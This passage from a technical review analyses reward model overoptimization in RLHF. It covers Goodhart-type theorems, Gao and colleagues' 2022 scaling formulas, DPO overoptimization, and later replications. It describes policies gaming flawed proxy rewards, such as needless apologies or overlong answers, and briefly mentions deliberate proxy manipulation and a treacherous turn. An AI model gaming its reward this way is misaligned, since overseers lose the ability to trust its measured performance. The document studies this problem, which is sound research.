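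In their other example, the error has a heavy tail and depends on the true value. The true value is never negative and averages 1, and very large errors occur almost only when it is close to zero. Selecting for a high proxy score lowers the average true value from 1 toward zero. The average falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, because a huge error then requires a true value even closer to zero. A lighter tail therefore doesn't prevent the loss if the largest errors are concentrated on the worst options.

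The loss can also be unlimited. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which true value has no lower limit and worse options have heavier-tailed errors. The errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of true value, so the usual accuracy checks would not detect the difference in tails. But as selection gets stronger, the average true value of the selected options falls without limit. Yudkowsky's ten actions failed for a similar reason, although the possible loss was limited.

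A small simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggests how such errors could arise in practice. A recommendation algorithm learns a user's taste from feedback, and the user's taste drifts toward whatever the algorithm has already shown. The designers choose among 100,000 versions of the algorithm using a test that underestimates the drift. Across all versions, the test score correlates at 0.8 with actual user satisfaction. The version with the best test score has an actual satisfaction of 986, while the best version reaches 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the example suggestive rather than compelling evidence about real systems.

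In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) go further than these theorems and argue that harmful overoptimization is plausibly the default, because the errors of a real objective are unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a better result. They add that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and therefore call for a limit on how strongly developers optimize general-purpose AI. They are right that independence is implausible for a reward model, but the theorems only show which error patterns are harmful, not which ones training tends to produce. Experiments are needed to determine whether the breaking point is predictable for a particular kind of reward model, which is one reason Gao and colleagues fitted curves to their results.

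### Proxies that leave something out

In the models so far, the proxy measures the right thing with errors. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study a proxy that is perfectly accurate but incomplete, as in Russell's remark about unconstrained variables. They describe the world by a list of features, such as happiness and beauty. People want more of every feature, but the proxy counts only some of them, and increasing any feature uses up limited resources.

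"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that if the optimizer settles on a final state, every feature the proxy omits is at its lowest possible value there. If an omitted feature were higher, the optimizer could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to increase a feature the proxy includes, and get a higher score.

Neth illustrates the theorem with two features, happiness x and beauty y, whose sum is the true value. Neither can fall below zero, and resources limit them to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The highest possible total is 6.64, with 3.32 of each. An optimizer that maximizes only happiness ends with 4.25 of happiness and no beauty.

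Suppose the optimizer starts with happiness and beauty both at 3. It can first use spare resources to raise happiness to 3.58, which raises the total from 6 to 6.58. After that, it can raise happiness only by reducing beauty. The total is back to 6 when happiness reaches 4, and it falls to 4.25 when happiness reaches 4.25 and beauty reaches 0. If beauty could fall to −10, happiness would rise by only another 0.07 and the total would drop to −5.7.

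This failure is sudden and extreme when plotted against the proxy. But the model has no measure of effort, and an optimizer might take a very long time to find the last 0.07 points. Neth points out that the theorem describes only the long run, not how fast an optimizer gets there. The theorem therefore doesn't predict the shape of a curve plotted against KL divergence or training steps.

The theorem also doesn't prove that the final state is bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell address this by adding a condition called compactness, which roughly means that gains in other features can't make up for endless losses in one. Under this condition, for any proxy and any level of true value, however low, there is an omitted feature that would bring true value down to that level or below if the feature's minimum were low enough.

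Neth objects that compactness is too weak, because real minimums may not be low enough for optimization to leave people worse off. In the example with happiness and beauty, compactness holds, but an optimizer that starts with 2 of each raises the total from 4 to 4.25 because beauty can't fall below zero. A NeurIPS 2020 reviewer of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* summarized the theorem as showing that an optimal agent performs arbitrarily poorly if it can reach an arbitrarily poor region, which also makes the result depend on how low the minimum is.

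Neth also considers the condition too strong, because it rules out any true value that has a lower limit. One could map the sum of happiness and beauty onto a scale from 0 to 1 without changing which states are better. Compactness would then fail, but the optimizer would still end in the same state, with no beauty.

He proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance holds if at least one omitted feature is above its minimum in every optimal feasible state, and it implies that optimizing the proxy does not reach an optimal state. Actual Balance holds if some omitted feature starts above its minimum and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum would be worse than the starting state. It implies that optimizing the proxy eventually makes things worse than they were at the start.

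Both conditions hold in the example when the optimizer starts with 3 of each feature, but only Minimal Balance holds when it starts with 2 of each. The optimizer misses 2.40 points of possible value in both cases, but people end up 1.75 points worse off than they started in the first case and 0.25 points better off in the second.

Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, since the theorem already shows that omitted features end at their minimum. Its advantage is that someone can check it in a particular case by asking whether any gain could compensate for losing the omitted feature entirely. Probably no gain could if the reward model ignores factual accuracy, but one may well do so if it ignores only small differences in tone.

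More basically, the model assumes that every feature always uses some resources. This excludes cases in which an omitted feature helps a counted one, as when rested drivers deliver faster. The assumption also makes the model fit some failures better than others. A response of limited length has to trade detail against brevity, but a language model can often become more accurate and clearer at the same time. Gao and colleagues nevertheless see a resemblance between this model and a reward model that fails to depend on relevant features. They note that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's toy environments produced curves very similar to their own.

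Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that an optimizer can reach the best state if its designers keep changing the proxy. At each point, the proxy has to include the features that matter most and least relative to the resources they use, while the other features stay fixed. Neth replies that designers would need to measure every feature and its effect on true value, and that people use proxies because they can't do this. He prefers to stop optimizing when true value starts to fall and then look for a better proxy, which requires knowing only whether true value is rising or falling. Even this can be hard to tell if the harm is delayed or has other causes.

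*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if no change of policy can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. If policies can choose at random with any probabilities, as language models do, this is almost impossible to achieve, because it requires either that one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score or that both rank all policies in the same order.

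A proxy can rank every response correctly and still be hackable, meaning that some change of policy raises the average proxy reward but lowers the average true value. Suppose three responses have true values of 0, 1 and 2 and proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 3. A policy that always gives the middle response averages 1 on both measures. A policy that gives the worst response 60 percent of the time and the best one 40 percent of the time averages 1.2 on the proxy but 0.8 in true value. Yet an optimizer that fully maximized this proxy would always give the best response, so knowing that a proxy is hackable is little help in predicting where training will lead. If the set of available policies is finite, useful unhackable proxies always exist.

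### How much information a safe objective needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about human preferences an objective that scores outcomes would have to contain before a very capable agent could safely maximize it.

Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set somewhere between two baselines. The higher baseline is an agent that knows nothing about its environment or about people's preferences. Such an agent is useless but harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over and stays there. A superintelligent robot that maximized an arbitrary reward function sets the lower baseline, because it would do far worse by rearranging the world to suit that function.

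To stay above the threshold, the objective must contain at least D / A bits of information about people's true preferences. D grows as safe outcomes become rarer among the outcomes an arbitrary objective would produce. A is the probability that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried, averaged over possible environments. The requirement rises as A shrinks because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible, so the objective has to identify many acceptable ones.

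For example, if the threshold is 0.5 on a scale where the best possible outcome scores 1, and the term for arbitrary objectives is 0.001, then D is about 4 bits. If A is one in a billion, the objective needs at least 4 billion bits. A choice between two given responses supplies at most one bit, so the 65,000 comparisons Stiennon and colleagues collected supply at most 65,000 bits. But reward models start from language models that have learned about human preferences from ordinary text, and that information also counts toward the total.

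The bound assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. Reward models are designed to violate this assumption. They are useful because they can learn from some responses how to score others.

Marklund and colleagues partly relax the assumption by sorting outcomes into groups. All outcomes in a group have the same value, and different groups remain independent. A becomes the probability that the agent can reach some outcome in the most attainable group. If a capable agent could almost always reach the group "the power grid works normally", A would be close to 1 and the example would require only about 4 bits.

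They doubt that generalization helps this much. If the environment is deterministic and the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable, grouping leaves A unchanged. But this is a strong condition, because a large group offers an agent many ways to succeed. The size of the bound therefore depends on how widely preferences generalize and how often an agent can reach at least one outcome in a good group, neither of which the theorem determines.

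Marklund and colleagues' last result concerns weaker optimization. They give the agent an objective much like the one in RLHF, with a KL penalty for moving away from a harmless starting policy. They prove that for any positive number of bits, some proxy and some strength of optimization lead to better results than the starting policy, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. The proof requires only that some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others. Together with the information bound, the law allows the same proxy to help under weak optimization and cause a catastrophe under strong optimization. It doesn't give developers a way to find the proxy, or to predict how large the improvement will be or how much further optimization would lead to catastrophe.

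## The 2022 experiment with a model as judge

A developer can't use the theorems to predict where the gold reward will peak for a particular reward model. Gao and colleagues measured this in 2022 and found that the gold reward rose and then fell smoothly, in a pattern that two short formulas describe well. They chose one of the formulas before collecting the data that tested it.

### The design

The experiment uses three kinds of model, all with OpenAI's GPT-3 architecture. The gold model is the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, which learned from human comparisons. The proxies are smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The policies have 1.2 billion or 6 billion parameters and had already learned to imitate human-written answers to a broad range of instructions.

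A policy generated pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the gold model scored both, with the higher-scoring response counted as preferred. This produced 100,000 comparisons. Gao and colleagues held out 10 percent to test how well the proxies predicted the preferred response and trained the proxies on the rest. They then optimized policies against the proxies with best-of-n or PPO, recording both proxy and gold rewards during optimization. They used no KL penalty except in one set of runs that tested its effect.

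The labels are more consistent than human labels. If the gold model scored one response 0.01 higher than another, that response was always labelled as better, whereas people would have split almost evenly. Gao and colleagues also tried drawing the labels at random according to the gold model's confidence, but the results were noisier. Fixed labels make the proxies miscalibrated, so the researchers rescaled the proxy rewards afterwards to match the gold model's confidence. They also set the initial policy's average reward to zero and scaled the gold reward to have a standard deviation of 1.

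For best-of-n, one large set of responses per prompt was enough for every value of n. Suppose a policy has written four responses, which form six pairs. The response with the highest proxy reward wins three pairs, the next wins two and the third wins one. If their gold rewards are g₁, g₂ and g₃, the average gold reward for best-of-2 is (3g₁ + 2g₂ + g₃)/6. The same counting works for larger sets and larger n, and OpenAI recommends it in its post because it uses samples more efficiently than drawing new ones each time.

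In the version published at a 2023 conference, Gao and colleagues add that the method gives only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably grows as the proxy approaches the gold model's size. They also note that reward models are substantially correlated. For example, if the proxy and the gold model both overrate long answers, a policy can exploit that bias without lowering its gold reward.

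### Two formulas

The formulas use d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues found

gold reward = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning

gold reward = d(α − β log d)

α and β are positive numbers fitted to the data, and they differ between proxies and between the two methods. A larger α makes the gold reward rise faster, and a larger β makes it start falling sooner.

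The best-of-n formula has slope α − 2βd, so the gold reward peaks at d = α/2β, where it equals α²/4β. (The caption to the paper's graph of predicted peaks mistakenly gives the peak's position, α/2β, as the maximum score.) The gold reward returns to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the distance to the peak and therefore four times the KL divergence.

The reinforcement-learning formula has slope α − β − β log d. It peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold reward is β times d. The gain falls back to zero at d = exp(α/β), which is e times the value of d at the peak, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence there.

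These ratios are the same for every α and β, so one table describes all the curves past their peaks.

| KL divergence, as a multiple of its value at the peak | Gold reward as a share of the peak, best-of-n | Gold reward as a share of the peak, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 83% | 92% |
| 4 | 0% | 61% |
| 7.4 | −195% | 0% |

Neither formula can produce a sudden drop just after the peak, so both would have fitted badly if the average gold reward had dropped within a fraction of a nat. The good fits are therefore evidence against such a drop, at least in the range that Gao and colleagues tested.

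The decline is faster when measured in training steps. Without a KL penalty, d grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, so a run that peaks after 1,000 steps would lose its whole gain by about step 2,700. OpenAI's earlier post reported that reinforcement learning could typically reach about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. If a run peaked there, under the formula it would lose its whole gain by about 74 nats.

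Invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2 show what the best-of-n formula implies in practice.

| n | KL in nats | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 |
| 220 million | 18.2 | 0.63 |
| 200 billion | 25 | 0 |

With these values, a developer who draws 60,000 responses instead of 1,400 uses 43 times as much computation and loses 7 percent of the gain. Losing half the gain would take 220 million responses per prompt. Best-of-n would require an impractical amount of computation long before it made the policy worse than it was initially.

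### How well the formulas predict

Someone who tries many formulas can usually find one that fits existing data, so Gao and colleagues tested their best-of-n formula on new data. They chose the formula when they had seen results only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The formula predicted the new gold rewards accurately.

This is a real prediction, but it covers only a short range of d. A sixtyfold increase in n raises d by only 30 percent, from 2.4 to 3.2. In the invented example, the new data would run from just before the peak to a loss of 7 percent, and would provide little evidence about what happens at 18 or 25 nats.

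The horizontal axis is also approximate. The KL values come from the standard best-of-n formula, which Beirami and colleagues proved to be an upper bound. They also proved that it exceeds the true value by at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the policy's most likely response. At n = 60,000, this guarantees a small error only if that probability is far below one in seven billion. Long answers can easily be that improbable, but two-word answers usually aren't. Where the formula overstates the KL divergence, the true decline per nat is steeper than the graph shows.

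The evidence for the reinforcement-learning formula is weaker. Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing all the data, though they then fitted α and β to part of the data and tested the fit on the rest. The formula must also be wrong for very small d, because its slope becomes infinite there. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) would fix this but made the extrapolations substantially worse.

Gao and colleagues also tried d(α − βdᵞ), with γ adjustable. Setting γ to 1 gives the best-of-n formula, but the best fits for reinforcement learning had a small γ, which makes the expression behave much like the one with log d. The slower decline under reinforcement learning therefore seems to be a real difference in the shape of the curve. They use the same formula to estimate the benefit of retraining the proxy in several rounds.

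They could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy reward. It looks almost proportional to d, but a straight line fits poorly, and their extrapolations were too low. This is inconvenient for developers, who can watch the proxy reward throughout training but usually have no cheap gold reward to compare it with.

### Proxy size and training data

Larger proxies delayed and raised the peak. In these runs, Gao and colleagues kept the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the training set at 90,000 comparisons. For best-of-n, α and β changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of proxy size. For reinforcement learning, a single α worked for all proxy sizes, while β fell as the proxies grew. They excluded two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters, which performed barely better than chance.

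A modest change in β can move the reinforcement-learning peak a long way because β appears inside an exponential. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79. Lowering β by the same 20 percent in the best-of-n example moves the peak only from 6.25 to 9.8 nats. A developer predicting a safe stopping point for reinforcement learning therefore needs a very accurate estimate of β.

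More training data also gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimization, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size stayed close to chance. Repeating a small dataset barely helped. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.693 on unseen comparisons. Averaged across sizes, the proxies' loss was 0.686 after training on 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes over the same 2,000, and 0.655 after a single pass over 8,000 different ones.

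Gao and colleagues were surprised that larger proxies did not cross the threshold noticeably earlier. This result contradicted others inside OpenAI, and they thought it might be peculiar to their setup. They also could not describe the effect of data on α and β as neatly as the effect of proxy size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias later found a formula for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons (*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, 2026).

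Gao and colleagues suspected that proxies with the same loss on unseen comparisons would withstand optimization equally well, whether that loss came from more parameters or more data. If so, developers could estimate a proxy's robustness from its loss, which takes little compute to measure, without optimizing against the proxy. They describe their results as weak support for this idea.

### Stronger policies and KL penalties

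Several of the early writers expected stronger optimizers to do more damage. This was true of optimizing the same policy for longer, since the gold reward kept falling after its peak, but not of using a more capable policy. When Gao and colleagues optimized policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy, the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same. The larger policy started from a higher gold reward and gained less. The pattern was similar with a 3-billion-parameter proxy.

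Gao and colleagues expected the larger policy to overoptimize sooner, or at least to learn faster over the same number of training steps. Instead, it moved a shorter distance in KL than the smaller one. They suggest that a larger policy may be a better model of the human demonstrations it learned from, and that this gives it no extra ability to exploit the proxy.

The 2022 experiment covered only two policy sizes, but a later experiment with three sizes agrees with it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters answered medical questions, and a weak AI judge gave them credit for each listed criterion it decided their answers met. A reference panel of judges then checked the credits. As training went on, the share of new credits that the panel rejected grew at a similar rate for all three policies.

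In the 2022 experiment, Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty, using a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy reward but left the gold reward unchanged. A stronger penalty only made the policy stop earlier on the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence, as ending the training sooner would have done. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may depend heavily on the training settings. PPO's own limit on each update also slowed the policy's drift from its starting point, even when they set the explicit penalty to zero.

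Reinforcement learning used more KL divergence than best-of-n, as in Stiennon and colleagues' experiment. Here it used more both to reach its peak gold reward and to fall from it. The two methods look more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward. On that graph, reinforcement learning starts with a larger gap between the two rewards but reaches a higher peak.

### What α and β might measure

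Gao and colleagues connect α and β to Manheim and Garrabrant's kinds of Goodhart effect. The simple kind of noise that Gao and colleagues analyzed makes the gold reward lag behind the proxy reward but never makes it fall, so they associate α with the lag and β with the fall. Proxy reward grows roughly in proportion to d. If it rises by 1.5 for each unit of d and α is 1, the difference of 0.5 per unit would be regressional Goodhart.

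Gao and colleagues attribute most of β to extremal Goodhart. For example, a proxy may have been trained only on comparisons in which the longer answer was better, and so reward length even when an answer is already too long. They had seen optimized policies write very long answers to prompts that called for short ones. Under this interpretation, β is lower for larger proxies because they are more reliable on unfamiliar responses.

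The fits don't test this explanation. Heavy-tailed errors, or errors that depend on the true value, can also make the gold reward rise and then fall. Best-of-n always selects from responses written by the initial policy, which also wrote the responses in the proxies' training pairs. The best of 60,000 responses may still be unlike anything in the training data, but the shape of the curve can't show whether the proxy failed because the response was unfamiliar or because the proxy made an error it could equally have made on an ordinary response.

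The interpretation of α has a further problem under reinforcement learning, because the value of α depends on the unit of KL divergence. If α = 1, β = 0.5 and the proxy reward rises by 1.5 per unit of d, the regressional part is 0.5. Fitting the same data with KL divergence in bits and converting the result back gives 0.41. The best-of-n formula doesn't have this problem. Gao and colleagues also point out that causal Goodhart would look much like the regressional kind in their data. The 2023 conference version keeps the interpretation of α but omits the interpretation of β.

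*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) shows that the fall in gold reward can vary a lot between proxies with similar accuracy in tests. With one gold model, optimizing against the proxies hardly lowered the gold reward, which the paper takes as a sign that regressional Goodhart dominated. With another gold model and similarly accurate proxies, the gold reward clearly declined for nearly every proxy. This makes it less likely that a quick accuracy test on unseen comparisons can replace the experiment.

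Gao and colleagues did not expect to see adversarial Goodhart, because their models were not capable enough to manipulate a proxy deliberately. They warn that their formulas may no longer hold once models can do this, possibly because of an abrupt change in behavior. The experiment is therefore not evidence against Bostrom's idea of a treacherous turn.

They also write that in the limit of optimization the β term leads to an unlimited loss. This can't be literally true of a language model whose responses have a maximum length. Such a model can write only finitely many responses, one of which has the lowest gold reward, so the curve has to level off. The experiment doesn't show how low the gold reward would be at that point.

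### Whether averages hide sudden failures

The smooth curves are averages over many prompts and responses. Gao and colleagues also show answers to a single riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", using the 1.2-billion-parameter policy and the 12-million-parameter proxy. The gold reward for these answers jumps up and down.

| n | Response with the highest proxy reward | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
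|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confused remarks about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

On this riddle, the policy gives the right answer, a sponge, at n = 10 but a wrong one by n = 30, when the gold reward drops by 0.64. The gold reward later recovers. The highest gold reward goes to a wrong answer, the pothole, which scores slightly above the sponge.

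Another sequence of draws would have jumped in different places, and averaging over many sequences smooths out the jumps even for a single prompt. Suppose 2 percent of a policy's responses exploit the proxy and outscore all the others. Best-of-n picks an exploit if at least one of the n draws is an exploit, which has probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ. This is 2 percent at n = 1, 18 percent at n = 10 and 87 percent at n = 100. If an exploit has a gold reward of −1 and any other response has a gold reward of 1, the average falls gradually, from 0.96 to 0.63 and then to −0.73.

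Rarer exploits would shift this decline to a larger n but wouldn't make it much steeper. Raising the chance of picking an exploit from 10 to 95 percent always takes about 28 times as many draws, which adds a little over 3 nats if exploits are rare. Even the sharpest flaw in a proxy therefore takes effect gradually under best-of-n, so a gradual curve is weak evidence that the proxy has no such flaw.

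In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with real responses. A small language model wrote 60,000 responses to one prompt. The proxy matched the true reward except among the few percent of responses it scored highest, where a higher proxy reward meant a lower true one. The average true reward under best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew.

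Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that, under best-of-n, the average true reward either moves in one direction as n increases or changes direction exactly once. This is correct if true reward itself changes direction at most once as proxy reward increases, but they state it for any bounded, non-negative true reward, which is too broad. Suppose responses are worth 1, except that the top 10 percent by proxy reward are worth 2, the top 0.1 percent are worth 0, and the top 0.001 percent are worth 2 again. The average is 1.1 at n = 1, 1.9 at n = 30, 0.2 at n = 10,000 and almost 2 at n = 1 million. So a developer who has found one peak can't be sure that the average won't rise again at larger n.

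Reinforcement learning has no built-in limit on how fast a single response can come to dominate a policy's output, so a policy could switch to an exploit on one kind of prompt within a few updates. Averaging over prompts can hide this. If the gold reward on each prompt fell from 1 to −1 within a tenth of a nat, but the drops were spread evenly between 5 and 25 nats, the average would fall by a steady 0.1 per nat over that range. If every prompt's reward dropped at the same point, the average would drop just as suddenly. The smooth curves in the 2022 experiment are therefore good evidence against a break that affects all prompts at once, but not against many small breaks at different times.

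Researchers have seen averages behave this way elsewhere in machine learning. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examines repeated attempts by language models at 128 mathematics problems. On each problem, the measure of failure shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, but the same measure, computed from the average success rate, shrinks much more slowly, as a power law. The slower decline comes from problems that a single attempt almost never solves. *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark of how AI systems learn from real-world environments, includes a proof that the jagged curves of many single tasks can average into a smooth one if the tasks have similar enough speeds and midpoints.

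Averaging over training runs can have the same effect. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), runs that differ only in their random starting point split into successes and failures. As the models get larger, the most common result jumps at a certain size, while the mean changes more smoothly. A developer who trains a single policy gets the result of one run, which a smooth mean may predict poorly.

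Gao and colleagues' design would make it easy to examine individual responses as well as averages, because the gold model can score every response with almost no effort. One could plot the share of responses with a gold reward below −2 against KL divergence. If overoptimization makes most responses slightly worse, that share would stay low well past the peak in average gold reward, but if it ruins a few responses completely, the share would start to rise while the average was still improving.

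## Repetitions with other training methods and more data

Since 2022, other researchers have checked whether gold reward also rises and then falls when they use training methods, models and amounts of data that Gao and colleagues did not test. They have usually found that it does, but some runs ended without any decline.

### Training without a separate reward model

Many developers now train the policy on comparisons directly, without fitting a reward model first. The best-known method, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses the fact that the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each response's initial probability by e^(r/β) and rescales. Read in reverse, any policy π is the best policy for the reward

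r(y) = β · log[π(y) / π₀(y)]

plus a constant that is the same for all responses to a prompt. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the policy until the formula assigns high probability to the judges' choices. The policy therefore has an implicit reward model built into it.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They used seven values of the penalty strength β to get policies at a range of KL divergences. GPT-4 compared each policy's summaries of 256 new posts with the summaries in the dataset, and the policy's win rate served as the gold reward.

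With all three methods, the win rate rose with KL divergence and then fell. When the penalty was weak, the win rate typically peaked after only a quarter of the training data and declined as the divergence kept growing. This decline began before the policy had seen any comparison twice, so repeated data can't have caused it. DPO and SLiC also produced a decline with a different language model and a dataset of conversations.

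Rafailov and colleagues fitted the 2022 reinforcement-learning formula to their win rates, and its error was half that of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the square root of KL divergence, fitted about as well as the 2022 formula. The 2022 formula for best-of-n is also a quadratic in d, so we can't tell from these data which of the two 2022 formulas is right. The choice matters beyond the peak, where the best-of-n formula predicts a much faster decline.

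GPT-4 win rates are also a weak gold measure. With 256 prompts, a win rate near 50 percent has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so small differences between policies may be noise. A win rate doesn't measure how badly a policy loses, so it would stay the same if summaries that already lose turned into gibberish. And because people supplied the training comparisons, part of the decline could reflect disagreement between them and GPT-4.

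The 1-billion-parameter policy's performance started to decline almost immediately, while the largest policy's performance declined less, and little or not at all with IPO. In the 2022 experiment, the policy's size hardly affected overoptimization, but larger proxies reduced it. These results are compatible because a larger policy trained with DPO also has a larger implicit reward model. Rafailov and colleagues found that this implicit reward depended much more on summary length in the smallest model than in larger models.

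They also found that, among models of the same size, neither the implicit reward model's accuracy on comparisons nor its training loss had a clear relationship with the policy's win rate. This counts against Gao and colleagues' suggestion that developers could judge a proxy's robustness from its loss, at least for direct methods.

The loss in these methods depends only on the two responses in each comparison, so a policy can minimize it while favoring responses that aren't in the data. This could explain the decline even though the methods never score new responses during training, and so never search for ones that a reward model overrates. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, equally likely at the start, and judges split evenly between the first two and never see the third. DPO's loss is then at its minimum whenever the first two are equally likely. A policy that gives them 50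 percent each is optimal, and so is one that gives them 1 percent each and the third 98 percent. In a small simulated task with a single comparison, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data.

### How much more comparisons help

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons raised the gold reward, but they had no neat formula for the effect. Aouad and colleagues derived one from a simple model and then tested it. In the model, each possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses suits any given prompt. If a developer has M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the average gain over the initial policy is at most

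σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K limits the gain because a budget of K nats allows roughly as much selection as picking the best of e^K responses, and the best of N normal draws is about √(2 log N) standard deviations above average. M limits the gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The developer knows nothing about responses that weren't compared, so can do no better than find the best of those 2pM. Aouad and colleagues also prove that well-chosen comparisons can achieve a gain within a constant factor of the bound.

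The table shows the bound for σ = 1 and p = 0.01. The middle column gives the KL divergence above which the comparisons, rather than the budget, limit the gain.

| Comparisons | Useful KL budget in nats | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| 6,000 | 4.8 | 3.1 |
| 60,000 | 7.1 | 3.8 |
| 300,000 | 8.7 | 4.2 |

Collecting 500 times as many comparisons does not even double the possible gain. Each tenfold increase justifies only about 2.3 nats of further optimization.

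Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as in 2022. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For some proxies, the labels were noisy, with about a third flipped. The researchers applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192 (a KL divergence of about 8 nats), and recorded the highest average gold reward that each proxy reached at any n. They also reweighted the 8,192 responses to approximate the best policy under a KL penalty.

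The peak gold reward closely followed a straight line in √(log M), with an R² between 0.95 and 0.99. Growth in proportion to √M or M fitted far worse, with an R² of about 0.7 to 0.8 and 0.5 to 0.6 respectively. But log M without the square root fitted nearly as well throughout, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. The two are hard to tell apart because √(log M) is almost a straight line in log M over this range, deviating by at most 4 percent of its total rise. The data are therefore stronger evidence for strongly diminishing returns than for the square root.

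The experiment also can't show whether some of the benefit attributed to more comparisons came from more varied prompts. Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000.

### Why a fall points to a faulty proxy

The law describes only how high the gold reward can get. A step in the proof is more informative about what happens to it afterwards. Aouad and colleagues use a proxy that equals the posterior mean of the gold reward, which is a response's average gold reward given the comparisons and correct assumptions about how rewards vary. They show that with this proxy, every policy's expected gold reward equals its expected proxy reward.

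So more optimization would not reduce the expected gold reward. A larger KL budget allows every policy that a smaller one allows, so the highest achievable proxy reward can't go down, and the expected gold reward equals it. Both level off once the policy has used all the information in the comparisons. Too little data can therefore explain why the gold reward levels off at a low value, but not why it falls.

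This is because a posterior mean accounts for uncertainty. If the comparisons provide no information about a response, its posterior mean is the average reward, so optimization does not favor it. A trained network may instead give it a very high score because it resembles responses that judges liked. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. A policy can exploit this rule by apologizing when there is nothing to apologize for.

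A posterior mean is a form of the correction that Smith and Winkler proposed for the optimizer's curse, so Yudkowsky's objection that the correction is only as good as its assumptions applies here too. The guarantee also holds only on average over the rewards that those assumptions allow, so gold reward could still fall in a single case through bad luck. But bad luck is unlikely to explain an average fall over many prompts and many proxies. In that case, the proxies probably contain errors that a correct use of the same comparisons would have avoided.

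### Further reinforcement learning and best-of-n experiments

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, reached much higher KL divergences than best-of-n can. They used PPO to optimize a 410-million-parameter policy against proxies with 70 or 160 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model supplied the labels. Beyond about 200 nats, the gold score fell steeply and became negative.

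They then repeated the process three more times, each time collecting new comparisons between responses from the latest policy. When they trained each new proxy on all the comparisons so far and restarted from the initial policy, the gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed, and the gold score stayed positive at high KL divergence. A small decline remained after four rounds in every version of the process. The curves average several training runs, grouped by KL divergence, so they could hide abrupt falls in single runs. Some runs went much worse than others, and their policies did not recover in later rounds when training resumed from a blend of old and new parameters.

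Khalaf and colleagues tested best-of-n with even smaller proxies, with 44 million parameters, trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons. They scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts and again found runs in which the gold reward peaked and then fell. They took their gold model from AlpacaFarm, a public test environment for RLHF, as did Wolf and colleagues and the earlier *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). A peculiarity of that model could affect all three results, so they are not fully independent.

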